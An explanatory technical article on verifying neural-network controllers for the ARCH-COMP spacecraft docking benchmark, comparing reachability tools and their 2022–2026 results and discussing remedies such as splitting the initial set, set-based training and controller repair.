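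A box is a zonotope whose generators point along the axes. To rotate or stretch a zonotope, the tool applies the same matrix to the centre and to each generator, which is exact, so rotation alone causes no wrapping. Shared factors also preserve linear dependencies, as α did in the braking example. But every tanh unit adds a generator for its error, so the docking network adds 514 per round (512 hidden units and two outputs) and more than 20,000 over 40 rounds. Tools keep the list short by replacing many small generators with a box, which brings back some wrapping. Zonotopes are also convex, so they cannot closely fit a set that the network has bent.

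CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which allow products and powers of the factors:

$$\left\{\, c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1] \,\right\}$$

The exponents E_ki are whole numbers. The factors α_k appear in several terms and represent the dependencies between variables, while each β_j appears only once and usually represents an error. If the speed is 0.24 + 0.04α and the thrust contains a term in α², the pair traces a curve, which an ordinary zonotope can only cover with a strip. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, introduced the compact form that CORA uses and found that it substantially reduced wrapping in nonlinear systems. Kochdumper and colleagues use the same factors for the set of thrusts and the set of states, so the combined set preserves how the policy's thrust depends on the state.

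This precision takes a lot of computation. The initial docking box needs four factors. If the tool approximates the tanh functions with parabolas in all three of the network's tanh layers, the thrust becomes a polynomial of degree 8 with up to 494 terms besides the constant. A second pass through the network would raise the degree to 64 and allow more than 800,000 terms. The tool therefore has to shorten the polynomial repeatedly, and each time it turns some dependencies into independent errors. In some layers, Kochdumper and colleagues also use straight lines, which add no new products of factors.

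A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. In POLAR-Express, a verification tool by Wang and colleagues, the polynomial's variables are the coordinates of the initial state. The tool therefore describes each later state as a function of the deputy's initial state, which keeps dependencies across many rounds. Wang and colleagues contrast this with CORA, whose factors do not represent the initial coordinates.

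The method's weak point is its interval remainder. In the plain version, the tool adds the intervals for speed and thrust as if they were independent, so the remainder behaves like the separate intervals in the braking example. With the linear policy, an error of 0.001 m/s would grow to 0.48 m/s in 40 rounds, even though the polynomial part is exact. In a polynomial zonotope, the same error is a generator, and the braking shrinks it along with the rest of the set. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slower results of two Taylor-model tools in their comparison to this growth of the remainder. One of those tools is POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express.

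POLAR-Express reduces the problem inside the network. It stores the layers' weights, multiplies them together and computes an interval only when it needs one, rather than multiplying an error box by each layer's weights and boxing the result. For each activation function, it also tries a Taylor polynomial and a Bernstein polynomial, which is built from values sampled across the interval. It chooses between them after combining each with the uncertain input, because Wang and colleagues found that the polynomial that has the smaller error on its own can leave the larger remainder after that step. In one example with a sigmoid unit, that polynomial left a remainder of about ±0.047, while the other left ±0.025.

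JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every round. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) developed the tool's algorithm around this conversion in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*. Each conversion loses some of the dependency, and the resulting errors accumulate over the rounds.

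CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it describes the network by linear bounds. It starts from the pair of lines for each neuron and substitutes them into one another, layer by layer, until it has two linear functions of the state for each thrust:

$$\underline{W}s + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(s) \;\le\; \overline{W}s + \overline{b}$$

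These bounds capture how the thrust depends on the state, which separate intervals do not. They are quick to compute on graphics processors, even for large networks. However, they do not capture the policy's curvature, and the gap between them widens as the set of states grows.

| Representation | Keeps | Loses | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Range of each variable | All relations between variables | One of immrax's two methods |
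| Zonotope | Linear relations | Curvature | JuliaReach (network) |
| Polynomial zonotope | Linear and curved relations | Detail removed when the tool shortens the polynomial | CORA |
| Taylor model | Relation to the initial state | Relations within the error interval | POLAR-Express, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach (plant) |
| Linear bounds | Linear response of thrust to state | Curvature | CROWN-Reach and immrax (network) |

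Published comparisons don't settle which representation is best. Kochdumper and colleagues reported that their method was faster than all its competitors on all but two benchmarks. A year later, Wang and colleagues reported that POLAR-Express was the fastest and tightest of seven tools, including CORA. Each group was testing its own tool. The comparison by Akinwande and colleagues is more persuasive because CORA did better than their own tool. They ran several tools on the same discrete-time equations, and CORA produced the smallest final set on six of the benchmark problems, while their own tool did so on two.

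### Following many steps at once with CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues released that tool, CLIPPER, in September 2026. The usual loop computes a reachable set for one time step, stores it and starts the next step. CLIPPER instead links a copy of the policy and the dynamics for every time step into one large graph. For docking, the graph contains 40 copies of the network, with 20,560 tanh units in total. CLIPPER can then pass linear bounds through the whole graph, so it can bound the deputy's state after 40 seconds directly in terms of its initial state.

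In the default of its two modes, which Akinwande and colleagues call concrete reachability, CLIPPER stores a box after each step. It calculates the lower and upper bounds of each variable separately, so docking takes eight calculations per step. Each calculation treats the policy and the plant as a single function of the current state. This avoids the dependency error in the braking example, where the next speed depends only on the present one. But the box at the end of the step discards the relations between variables. For instance, deputies that have been moving outward quickly tend to be further from the chief, but the box also includes fast outward-moving deputies at the edge nearest the chief.

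When a check fails, CLIPPER switches to symbolic reachability. It keeps the linear bounds as functions of the initial state and carries them from step to step without turning them into boxes. In the linear braking example, the bound after 40 seconds would be exactly (5/6)⁴⁰ times the initial speed. In a real network, each tanh unit adds an error. The tool still needs the boxes from the first mode, because they determine the range of inputs over which it has to bound each part of the system. If those boxes are large, the lines it draws around the tanh curves will be loose, and so will the symbolic bounds.

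Branch and bound is CLIPPER's way of tightening them. It keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole initial set, and repeats the following:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the property, drop the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, look for a real violation, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is none, divide the subproblem in two and put both parts back on the list.

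Once the list is empty, the property holds for the whole initial set. To choose where to cut, CLIPPER estimates from gradients how much each possible cut would improve the bound. It can cut the range of a neuron's input or the range of a state variable, at the initial state or a later one. For example, it could separate trajectories by whether their speed at second 15 is above some value. Verifiers for a network on its own cannot make this kind of cut because they have no later states.

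After a cut at a later step, the bounds for one half are valid only for trajectories that pass through that half. CLIPPER therefore recalculates the boxes starting from each half, computes new symbolic bounds over the remaining steps and checks each half separately. Every half must pass. The checks cover all trajectories, because each one goes through at least one half.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the benefit of these later cuts on two other benchmarks, a simple car and a rotating rigid body, allowing 96 subproblems in each case. Compared with cutting only at the start, cutting at later steps as well reduced the volume of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, and took 25% and 15% longer. The gain is useful but small compared with the growth that a lost dependency can cause over 40 steps.

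In all the competition benchmarks, CLIPPER cut states and never neurons. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from the plant rather than the comparatively small networks. That explanation can't apply to docking, where the plant is linear and needs no approximation, so the error has to come from the tanh units and the boxes.

CLIPPER's result on the docking benchmark was inconclusive, and two limitations affect what it can prove there. It reports its sets as upright boxes, so it is still subject to wrapping, the main weakness identified in its paper. It also replaces the exact motion over each second with an Euler step, which moves the deputy at its initial velocity for the whole second, so new thrust does not affect position until the next second. For a given sequence of thrusts, the position error adds up to about half a second times the total change in velocity,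 or roughly half a metre at most for a deputy that obeys the speed limit. This shifts the speed limit by only about 0.001 m/s, but a proof for the Euler model would still need one error term to cover the real motion and another to cover the times between samples.

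## What the tools have achieved on the docking benchmark

No tool verified the docking benchmark for its full initial set in any of the five competitions from 2022 to 2026. The best result is JuliaReach's proof for a quarter of that set. No tool found a violation of the speed limit either, so it is still unknown whether the policy obeys the limit from every initial state.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

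In this table, a dash means that the tool did not take part that year.

| Tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Not verified | Unknown, 74 s | Unknown, 80 s | Unknown, 100 s | Unknown, 95 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | Tiny set verified, 0.5 s | Quarter of the set verified, 4 s | Same quarter, 4 s | Same quarter, 7 s |
| NNV | Not verified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | – |
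| POLAR | Not verified | – | – | – | – |
| GoTube | – | – | Smaller set, at 90% confidence, 54 s | – | – |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | No result listed | No result listed | No result listed |
| immrax | – | – | – | No result listed | No result listed |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gathered the 2022 results from the developers' own machines. The competition moved to a shared server the next year, so the later times can be compared with one another. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) states that CORA spent 12 seconds on random simulations of docking, which found no violation, and 61 seconds on set computation, which did not produce a proof. Docking was the only benchmark that CORA left undecided that year.

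JuliaReach verified the docking benchmark for the same small initial set in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists the result as verified, with a label showing that the initial set is small. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) list it as unknown because their verdicts refer to the full initial set.

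GoTube, from the Austrian company DatenVorsprung, gives a weaker guarantee. It builds a tube that contains, with a chosen probability, all the runs that start in a ball of initial states. The developers chose 90%, which leaves up to a 10% chance that the tube misses part of the reachable set, so the method is not sound. At that confidence, GoTube verified the speed limit for an initial set with half the original radius, which in four dimensions is a sixteenth of the volume. Its tick for the full initial set covers "trajectories only", meaning that GoTube enclosed the runs but did not show that they obey the speed limit.

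The entries without a result don't show whether the developers tried the benchmark, so they are not the same as unknown verdicts. The developers may have had practical reasons to skip it. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted that some software could not read the docking network's file without changes because it did not support the file's input and output transformations.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and several other tools on their discrete-time version of the docking task, which leaves out the motion between samples. No tool solved it, so that motion is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

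The competition's longest docking run took 100 seconds, but Sasaki and colleagues list proofs that took CORA 412 seconds on a robot navigation task, JuliaReach 825 seconds on a double pendulum and CROWN-Reach almost an hour on a quadrotor. Developers also tune their tools by hand for each benchmark, and CORA's team aimed for a balance between precision and computing time. The results therefore don't show what these tools could do on docking with an hour of computation and settings chosen for precision alone.

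### Simulations found no violation

The unknown verdicts do not mean that the policy is unsafe. None of CORA's random simulations broke the speed limit, and JuliaReach's developers report that their simulations indicate that the controller is correct. Kresse and colleagues did a thousand runs from a larger square around the benchmark's starting positions, and all were safe.

Simulations with starting states drawn uniformly from the initial set rarely begin where the policy has the least room for error. Only about 0.1% of the set lies within 0.05 m/s of the speed limit, all of it near the corner at (70, 70) m with nearly the maximum velocity on both axes.

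Simulating from the corners of the set would test this region directly, and the method has worked on other benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both falsified a double-pendulum controller by starting every variable at its highest value. The docking set has 16 corners, so the test needs only 16 short runs. If any run broke the limit and a recomputation with enclosures confirmed it, the benchmark would be falsified. Sixteen safe runs would not prove the controller safe, but they would have found no violation in the most obvious place to look.

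### How JuliaReach's proved set grew

In 2023, JuliaReach could prove the speed limit only for a tiny box in the middle of the initial set. A year later it proved the limit for a box that covers every starting position in the benchmark and half the velocity range on each axis.

| | Proved in 2023 | Proved in 2024–2026 | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 87 to 89 m | 70 to 106 m | 70 to 106 m |
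| ẋ and ẏ | ±0.01 m/s | ±0.14 m/s | ±0.28 m/s |
| Highest starting speed | 0.014 m/s | 0.198 m/s | 0.396 m/s |
| Smallest starting margin | 0.439 m/s | 0.205 m/s | 0.007 m/s |

As shares of the full set's volume, the two proved boxes are

$$\frac{2^2 \times 0.02^2}{36^2 \times 0.56^2} \approx 0.000004 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{36^2 \times 0.28^2}{36^2 \times 0.56^2} = \frac14$$

In one year, the proved box became 18 times as wide in each position and 14 times as wide in each velocity, and it has not grown since. Its volume grew about 63,500-fold, which makes the change look larger than it was because volume in four dimensions multiplies four widths. Covering the full benchmark with JuliaReach now requires only doubling the velocity range, but that removes almost all of the margin.

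The cause of the jump is unclear. Between 2023 and 2024, the developers relaxed the error tolerance for the plant's motion from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.5 and lowered the order of the Taylor expansion in time from 5 to 3. These changes don't affect soundness, but they shouldn't make the enclosure tighter. The developers made similar changes for the quadrotor, where the proved set stayed the same size. The improvement may have come from another part of the software, or the 2023 version may have been able to prove a larger box than its developers reported.

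Both proofs depend on what the network does. Every start in either box is well within the speed limit, but full thrust on both axes would break the limit between one and two seconds after the worst start in the larger box, and between three and four seconds after a start in the tiny box. JuliaReach has therefore shown that the policy never accelerates in this way from any start in either box.

Every start in the larger box is slower than 0.2 m/s, so the proof covers none of the faster starts, which make up about 60% of the full set. The unproved starts are those with a velocity above 0.14 m/s on at least one axis, and they include more than a third of the starts slower than 0.2 m/s. For example, a deputy that moves at 0.15 m/s along x and not at all along y lies outside the box, even though it is slower than many of the proved starts.

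### The nonlinear property

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, a nonlinear property that is "one of a kind in this competition". In the other benchmarks, the tools check whether the state enters or avoids a region with flat sides, or whether one linear expression stays above another. To check the speed limit, they must compare the lengths of two vectors, and the formula for each length contains a square root.

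The speed limit is nonlinear, so a tool that accepts only linear properties cannot check it as written. This may explain why some tools have no docking result. It doesn't explain CORA's failure, because a set-propagation tool checks the property only after computing the enclosure, so the property cannot make the enclosure explode. JuliaReach has also proved the speed limit for a quarter of the initial set.

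The nonlinearity is also easy to remove at little cost. The distance d is never less than (x + y)/√2, and the two are equal when x = y. The speed can be replaced by its projections onto 64 evenly spaced directions φᵢ, as Mandal and colleagues did with 400. Together these give 64 linear conditions:

$$\dot x\cos\varphi_i + \dot y\sin\varphi_i \;\le\; 0.9988\left(0.2 + 2n\,\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,64$$

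The factor 0.9988 is cos(π/64), which allows for velocities that point between two of the directions. Any state that satisfies all 64 conditions therefore obeys the speed limit.

At the tightest corner, where x = y = 70 m, the replacement uses 0.0005 m/s of the 0.007 m/s margin. It uses the most, about 0.006 m/s, at (70, 106) m and (106, 70) m, where the margin is at least 0.065 m/s. A tool that handles only linear properties could therefore attempt the benchmark with almost no loss of precision.

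A careless check can still go wrong if it compares the highest speed anywhere in the tool's enclosure with the limit at the shortest distance, because it may pair the speed of a deputy far from the chief with the limit for one nearby. The limit varies by about 0.1 m/s across the initial positions, so this mistake could introduce an error far larger than the smallest margin. The error would come from losing the relation between position and velocity, which could also spoil the check of a linear property.

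### The growing enclosure

CORA's developers have reported every year since 2023 that the reachable set for docking "explodes over time". The axis of their 2026 plot of the deputy's x position gives an idea of the scale. It runs from −50 to 200 m, whereas a deputy that starts in the initial set and obeys the speed limit must stay between about 52 and 127 m for the whole 40 seconds.

Even with no other information about the policy, the 1 N limit on each thrust is enough to show that x stays between about −10 and 186 m. The length of the plot's axis suggests that CORA's enclosure ends up almost this wide or wider. If so, by the end of the run the enclosure contains hardly any information about what the policy does, and no method of checking the speed limit against it could give a proof.

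The plant and the number of steps are unlikely to explain why docking is hard to verify. Docking has a linear plant with four state variables and runs for 40 control steps. In 2026 CORA took 33 seconds to verify the quadrotor benchmark, which has a nonlinear plant with twelve state variables and runs for 50 control steps. It also verified a cart that balances a pole through 500 control steps, but for a reduced set of initial states.

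The network is a more likely source. The docking controller's two hidden layers are wide, with 65,536 weights between them, compared with 8,192 between the quadrotor's three hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues still describe the docking controller as being on the simpler side. Wide layers increase the error from lost dependencies, and the large initial set loosens the bounds on each tanh unit.

It is less clear how far this explanation applies to JuliaReach, because its developers say only that the tool is not precise enough to prove the full set. CORA's team has reported a result for a smaller set on the cart and pole, but not on docking. Running CORA on JuliaReach's box would show whether lower velocities keep CORA's enclosure from growing too large. It would also provide a second check on a proof that so far comes from a single tool.

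### The thin margin

The margin at the tightest corner is only 0.007 m/s, which could explain a failure in the first few seconds, before errors have had time to build up. Even a slightly loose enclosure could be enough to fail the check there.

The margin is thin only in the small part of the initial set that is close to the limit, so much of the unproved 75% may be no harder to verify than the part JuliaReach has already proved. The tool analyses the docking box as a whole, so one failed check at one corner prevents a proof for all of it.

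The margin could also shrink during the flight. Training rewards the policy for reaching the chief and penalises it for breaking the speed limit, so flying just below the limit may earn a high reward. A deputy that starts slowly could then spend much of the 40 seconds close to the limit. The competition's docking plots show position, so checking for this would mean recording the smallest gap between speed and limit in each simulation.

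JuliaReach's smaller box halves the velocity range, which gives the tanh units narrower inputs and so slows the enclosure's growth. It also increases the smallest margin 28-fold. Either effect could have made the proof possible, so the result does not show whether the thin margin or the growing enclosure was the obstacle on the larger box.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The tools already compute when the speed check first fails and how wide the enclosure is at that moment, so this evidence is the easiest to collect. A failure in the first second or two, with a narrow enclosure, would suggest that the thin margin is the cause. A failure after 20 seconds, with an enclosure tens of metres wider than the spread of the simulated runs, would suggest that the cause is the enclosure's growth.

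Other experiments would change one part of the task and leave the rest alone:

- Replace the speed limit with the 64 linear conditions. If a tool then succeeds on the full set, the nonlinear property was the obstacle.
- Raise the constant in the speed limit from 0.2 to 0.3 m/s. The policy, the initial set and the enclosures stay the same, but the smallest margin rises from 0.007 to 0.107 m/s. If the tool then succeeds, the thin margin was the obstacle.
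- Divide the initial set into small boxes and record which ones fail. Failures only near the fast corner at (70, 70) m would point to a thin starting margin. Failures throughout the set would point to growth, or to a policy that flies close to the limit from many different starts.

The explanation may differ between tools. For CORA, the best-supported explanation is the growing enclosure, and an extra 0.1 m/s of margin would probably not be enough for a proof. For JuliaReach, the published results fit either a growing enclosure or a thin margin. The nonlinear property is the least supported explanation for both tools.

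## What to change when the tool cannot decide

If the tool returns "unknown", an engineer can either use more computation on the same claim or change the claim to one the tool can prove. Splitting the initial set is the natural first step because it leaves the claim unchanged. Easier starting conditions, a different network or a different kind of controller may also make a proof possible, but the proof then applies to different flights or a different controller.

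### Splitting the initial set

*Splitting* divides the initial set into smaller boxes, which the tool verifies separately. Every starting state lies in some box, so if all the boxes pass, the original claim holds. If some fail, the proof still covers the others, and the failed boxes are the best places to look for a real violation.

Smaller boxes help because the bounds on a tanh unit tighten faster than the box shrinks. When the unit's weighted sum lies between 0.40 and 0.56, the parallel lines that bound tanh give an error of ±0.0047. Splitting that interval in half reduces the error to about a quarter of that, ±0.0012, in each half.

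The drawback of splitting is that the number of boxes grows quickly. A tool that cuts each of d variables into k parts has to verify k^d boxes. Docking has four variables, so cutting each into two parts gives 16 boxes, four parts gives 256, and ten parts gives 10,000.

Sasaki and colleagues report that in 2026 CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor benchmark by dividing the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes, which took 3,466 seconds even though the tool processed the boxes in parallel. Only six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables are uncertain at the start, and CROWN-Reach divided four of them. Dividing each of the six into eight parts would have produced 262,144 boxes and, at the same rate, taken about ten days.

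It therefore pays to cut only the variables that matter. In docking these are probably the velocities, since JuliaReach can already handle the full range of positions when it halves the velocity range. Suppose the tool cuts each velocity into four parts, 0.14 m/s wide, and leaves the positions whole. The 16 boxes fall into three groups:

| Boxes | Share of the initial set | Highest starting speed | Smallest margin |
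|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in the centre, already proved | 25% | 0.198 m/s | 0.205 m/s |
| 8 along the edges | 50% | 0.313 m/s | 0.090 m/s |
| 4 in the corners | 25% | 0.396 m/s | 0.007 m/s |

JuliaReach's proof for the centre took about 7.5 seconds. If each of the remaining twelve boxes took as long, they would take about 90 seconds in total, less than CORA's inconclusive run. Proving the eight edge boxes alone would raise the proved share from 25% to 75%.

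The corner boxes would probably need a second cut. Halving each of them in all four variables gives 64 boxes, which take about eight minutes to compute. In 60 of them, every start is at least 0.035 m/s below the limit. The other four make up 1.6% of the initial set and still have the 0.007 m/s margin. Cutting cannot increase that margin, but smaller boxes narrow the range of thrusts the tool must allow for there. Dividing the whole initial set into eight equal parts in each variable would give boxes of the same width in velocity, but the 4,096 boxes would take eight and a half hours.

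JuliaReach's developers split the initial set on four other benchmarks in 2026 but report no split for docking. CLIPPER chooses its splits automatically and was still inconclusive on its version of the docking task, so splitting may not be enough.

Whether splitting is enough depends on why the enclosure grows. In the linear braking example, a tool that stores speed and thrust as separate intervals loses the dependency between them, and its enclosure widens 476-fold in 40 seconds, whatever the starting width. To end up no wider than the original interval, the tool would have to cut the velocity on each axis into 476 parts, which makes more than 226,000 boxes for two axes. Splitting works much better on errors that come from the curvature of tanh, because a small enough box can keep these errors from building up.

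### A smaller network and an easier start

A docking proof becomes much easier with a smaller network and a narrower set of starts. Wang and colleagues set up such a task in 2023 to compare POLAR-Express with six other tools:

| | Easier task | ARCH-COMP benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 64 tanh units | Two of 256 tanh units |
| Network inputs | State, speed, speed limit | State |
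| Starting x and y | 24 to 26 m | 70 to 106 m |
| Starting ẋ and ẏ | Exactly −0.1378 m/s | −0.28 to 0.28 m/s |
| Length | 120 steps | 40 steps |

The smaller network has about 4,600 weights, a fifteenth as many as the benchmark network. POLAR-Express verified the speed limit in about 45 seconds, JuliaReach in 37 and CORA in 34. NNV returned "unknown" after 74 seconds. Verisig 2.0 and a combination of the network verifier α,β-CROWN with the plant tool Flow\* also returned "unknown", each after more than 50 minutes. The seventh tool, RINO, crashed.

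The start is easier partly because it leaves more room below the limit. The tightest case is at (24, 24) m:

$$v = \sqrt{2}\times 0.1378 = 0.195 \text{ m/s}$$

$$0.2 + 2n\sqrt{24^2+24^2} = 0.270 \text{ m/s}$$

The easier task has a margin of 0.075 m/s, ten times the benchmark's. The deputy also does not need to brake, because with its thrusters off it drifts towards the chief for the whole two minutes without exceeding 0.195 m/s, which is within the speed limit at any distance. At the benchmark's tightest corner, a coasting deputy soon breaks the limit. The proof still depends on the network, because one second of full thrust on both axes in the direction of motion would break the limit in the easier task too.

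CORA proved the same speed limit here over three times as many steps, which suggests that the benchmark's larger network and wider initial set caused its failure there. For JuliaReach, the initial set seems to matter more than the network, because in 2023 it proved the limit for the full-size network from a square that was also 2 m wide. Nobody has reported testing the smaller network with the benchmark's full initial set.

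CORA's verdict deserves some caution because Wang and colleagues found soundness problems with the tool on two other benchmarks. On one of them, its enclosure did not contain the simulated runs. Two other tools reached the same verdict on docking, so the result does not depend on CORA.

The proved claim is too narrow to be of much use in flight. It covers starting positions within a 2 m square and exactly one starting velocity, so it does not apply to a deputy that arrives one millimetre per second faster. An engineer could widen the range of starting positions and velocities step by step until the tools fail, to find how large a range they can prove for the smaller network. The smaller network would also have to dock well enough to be worth flying.

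### Training the network to be verifiable

Engineers can also train the network so that the enclosures of its possible outputs stay small, instead of making the network smaller. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced a method that passes sets of inputs through the network during training. The method encloses the set of possible outputs and gives each output its own gradient, which pulls it towards the centre of the set, so the weight updates shrink the enclosure.

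Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm trains the policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Each training step works as follows:

1. Surround the current state with a small box of radius ε.
2. Enclose all the actions that the policy could choose from that box, and all the values that the critic could assign to them.
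3. Carry out the action at the centre of the set and record the reward.
4. Adjust both networks to make their central outputs better and their output sets smaller.

For the critic, the loss is

$$E = \tfrac12 (c-y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\ln(\text{diameter})$$

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, y is the value it should have predicted and η sets how much weight the size of the set receives. Because of the logarithm, halving a set always lowers the loss by the same amount, so the pressure to shrink does not fade as the sets get smaller. The policy's update follows the same pattern, with a term that raises the expected reward and penalties on the sizes of both output sets.

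Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting policies with input errors up to nine times as large as for policies from standard training.

The ARCH-COMP navigation benchmark tests the effect on a closed loop. A simulated robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Two networks of the same size control it, one from standard reinforcement learning and one from set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

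| Tool | Standard network | Set-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA had to split the initial set repeatedly to verify the standard network. Set-based training made the proof about 180 times faster for CORA but only six times faster for CROWN-Reach. CORA may have gained more because the training method comes from the same university group and also uses zonotopes. JuliaReach, which failed on the standard network, verified the set-trained one. In discrete time, Akinwande and colleagues measured a drop in verification time from 865 to 106 seconds for CLIPPER and from 265 to 7.4 seconds for CORA. All these comparisons use the same two networks, so they don't show how much the benefit varies from one training run to the next.

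Nobody has yet shown that set-based training makes the docking benchmark provable. The navigation robot starts in a square 0.2 m wide with its heading and speed known exactly, a much smaller set of starting states than in the docking benchmark. Set-based training may also make the controller perform worse. A policy with small output sets responds weakly to changes in the state, but a deputy near the speed limit has to respond to its speed. In the linear braking example, halving the thrust from −2v to −v cuts the growth of separate intervals over 40 seconds from 476-fold to 25-fold, but the deputy also brakes half as hard. An engineer would have to choose η so that the network still brakes when necessary.

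A related method, *certified training*, puts the verifier's bound on the required property directly into the loss. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that this works because the verifier's linear bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights. During training, the algorithm also splits regions of the state space into smaller ones and adds them to the training data. In a quadrotor example, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Set-based training, by contrast, shrinks the outputs even when their size isn't what prevents the proof.

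### Repairing the controller where the proof fails

Retraining changes a policy everywhere, including where it already worked. Kresse and colleagues avoid this with ReachECO, which uses a failed reachability analysis to decide which parts of a controller to change.

This approach needs a special type of controller, one that divides the state space into a very large number of box-shaped cells and applies one fixed thrust in each. It can still be trained by gradient descent, and it runs as a circuit of small lookup tables. Inside a cell the thrust is known exactly, so the tool has no tanh curve to bound, but it has to split the reachable set wherever the set crosses from one cell into another.

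ReachECO follows the reachable set forward until a box fails the safety check. It then looks for a different thrust that keeps every state in that box safe. If none exists, the mistake happened earlier, so the search moves back one step and looks for a thrust that is safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds a safe alternative or runs out of earlier steps. A solver then combines the changes, since two repairs may require different thrusts in the same cell, and the analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

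Kresse and colleagues trained three docking controllers of this type, and ReachECO certified all of them as safe until docked. In the controller that had behaved worst in simulation, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. They compared methods on a cruise-control task, where repair changed about 8% of the cells and fine-tuning the same type of controller changed 97%. The repaired cruise controllers also earned more reward than the originals.

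Repair can be useful even when nobody knows whether the violation is real, because once the repaired controller is proved safe, the engineer no longer needs to know whether the original was. For the simulated car whose 1,000 test runs were all safe, ReachECO changed 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds, although the original controller may already have been safe.

The ReachECO result is the strongest docking result among these remedies, because it covers the flight up to docking. It does not resolve the ARCH-COMP benchmark, whose tanh network has no cells to patch, so an engineer who wants to use ReachECO has to choose a suitable controller before training.

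### A linear controller with a small neural correction

Another option is to let a conventional controller do most of the work and use the network only for a correction. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, analysed a docking controller of this kind. Its thrust command is

$$F = K s + w(s)$$

where s is the deputy's state, K is a fixed matrix and w(s) is the output of a network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units. They chose K by the linear-quadratic method, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared thrusts. The network learned its correction from examples. The analysis also allows each thruster to deliver up to 5% more or less force than the controller commands.

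They proved a bound on the *incremental gain*, which measures how strongly disturbances affect the motion. Take two runs with states s and s′ and with disturbance forces d and d′ added to the thrust. A gain bound g means that, for every number of steps N,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}\|s_k-s'_k\|^2 \;\le\; g^2\sum_{k=0}^{N}\|d_k-d'_k\|^2 + \chi(s_0,s'_0)$$

where χ depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal.

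A full analysis, which represents every neuron, gave g = 1.15. The simplest alternative summarises the whole network by one number, the most its output can change per unit of input, and gave g = 1.79 at best. Wang, Seiler and colleagues' method gave g = 1.23. Its main calculation depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the network's depth, so it also works for networks too deep for the full analysis.

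Suppose a disturbance of 0.1 N pushes the deputy for ten seconds. The square root of the summed squares of the disturbance is 0.32, and multiplying it by 1.15 gives 0.36. The deputy's position therefore always stays within 0.36 m of where it would be in an undisturbed run from the same start, and its velocity stays within 0.36 m/s. This bound holds for every start and has no time limit, and no reachable-set proof for the benchmark can establish such a bound.

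But this bound limits the difference between two runs, while the speed limit applies to each run by itself. Two deputies flying side by side at 1 m/s differ little, yet both break the limit. The analysis also proves that undisturbed runs from different starts approach each other, but they could do so while flying too fast. To derive a speed bound, an engineer would need one run known to be safe and an explicit value of χ for every other start, and Wang, Seiler and colleagues report only the gain.

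The bound also implies that this controller could not fly with the benchmark's thrusters. One constant disturbance would hold the deputy at rest at (70, 70) m, and another would hold it at rest at the chief. These positions are 99 m apart, so by the gain bound the disturbances must differ by at least 99/1.15 = 86 N. The orbital terms account for less than 0.01 N of that difference, so the controller's thrust commands at the two positions must also differ by about 86 N. The benchmark's thrusters deliver at most 1 N per axis. The model has no thrust limit. If it did, no finite gain could hold for every disturbance, because a steady push stronger than the thrusters would carry the deputy away.

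The same structure could still help with a reachable-set proof. Take the linear braking example and add a neural correction that can never exceed 0.05 N:

$$v' = v - \frac{2v}{12} + \frac{w}{12}, \qquad |w|\le 0.05$$

Whatever the network's weights are, the speed settles to within 0.05/2 = 0.025 m/s of zero, and a tool can prove this without analysing the network. This rule only stops the deputy. A docking controller would also need a pull towards the chief, but the principle is the same. But the network controls only 5% of a thruster's force, so it has little room to improve on the linear controller. Allowing a larger correction gives it more room, but the tool then has to bound the network's output more precisely.

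## Proving safety and docking without a time limit

Most of these remedies help a tool complete the same kind of proof, which covers a fixed number of steps. Enclosures for the first 40 seconds don't bound the spacecraft's state after that. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* presents repeated one-step enclosures as a way to check safety over a finite horizon. A longer computation covers more of the flight, but error can accumulate over more steps.

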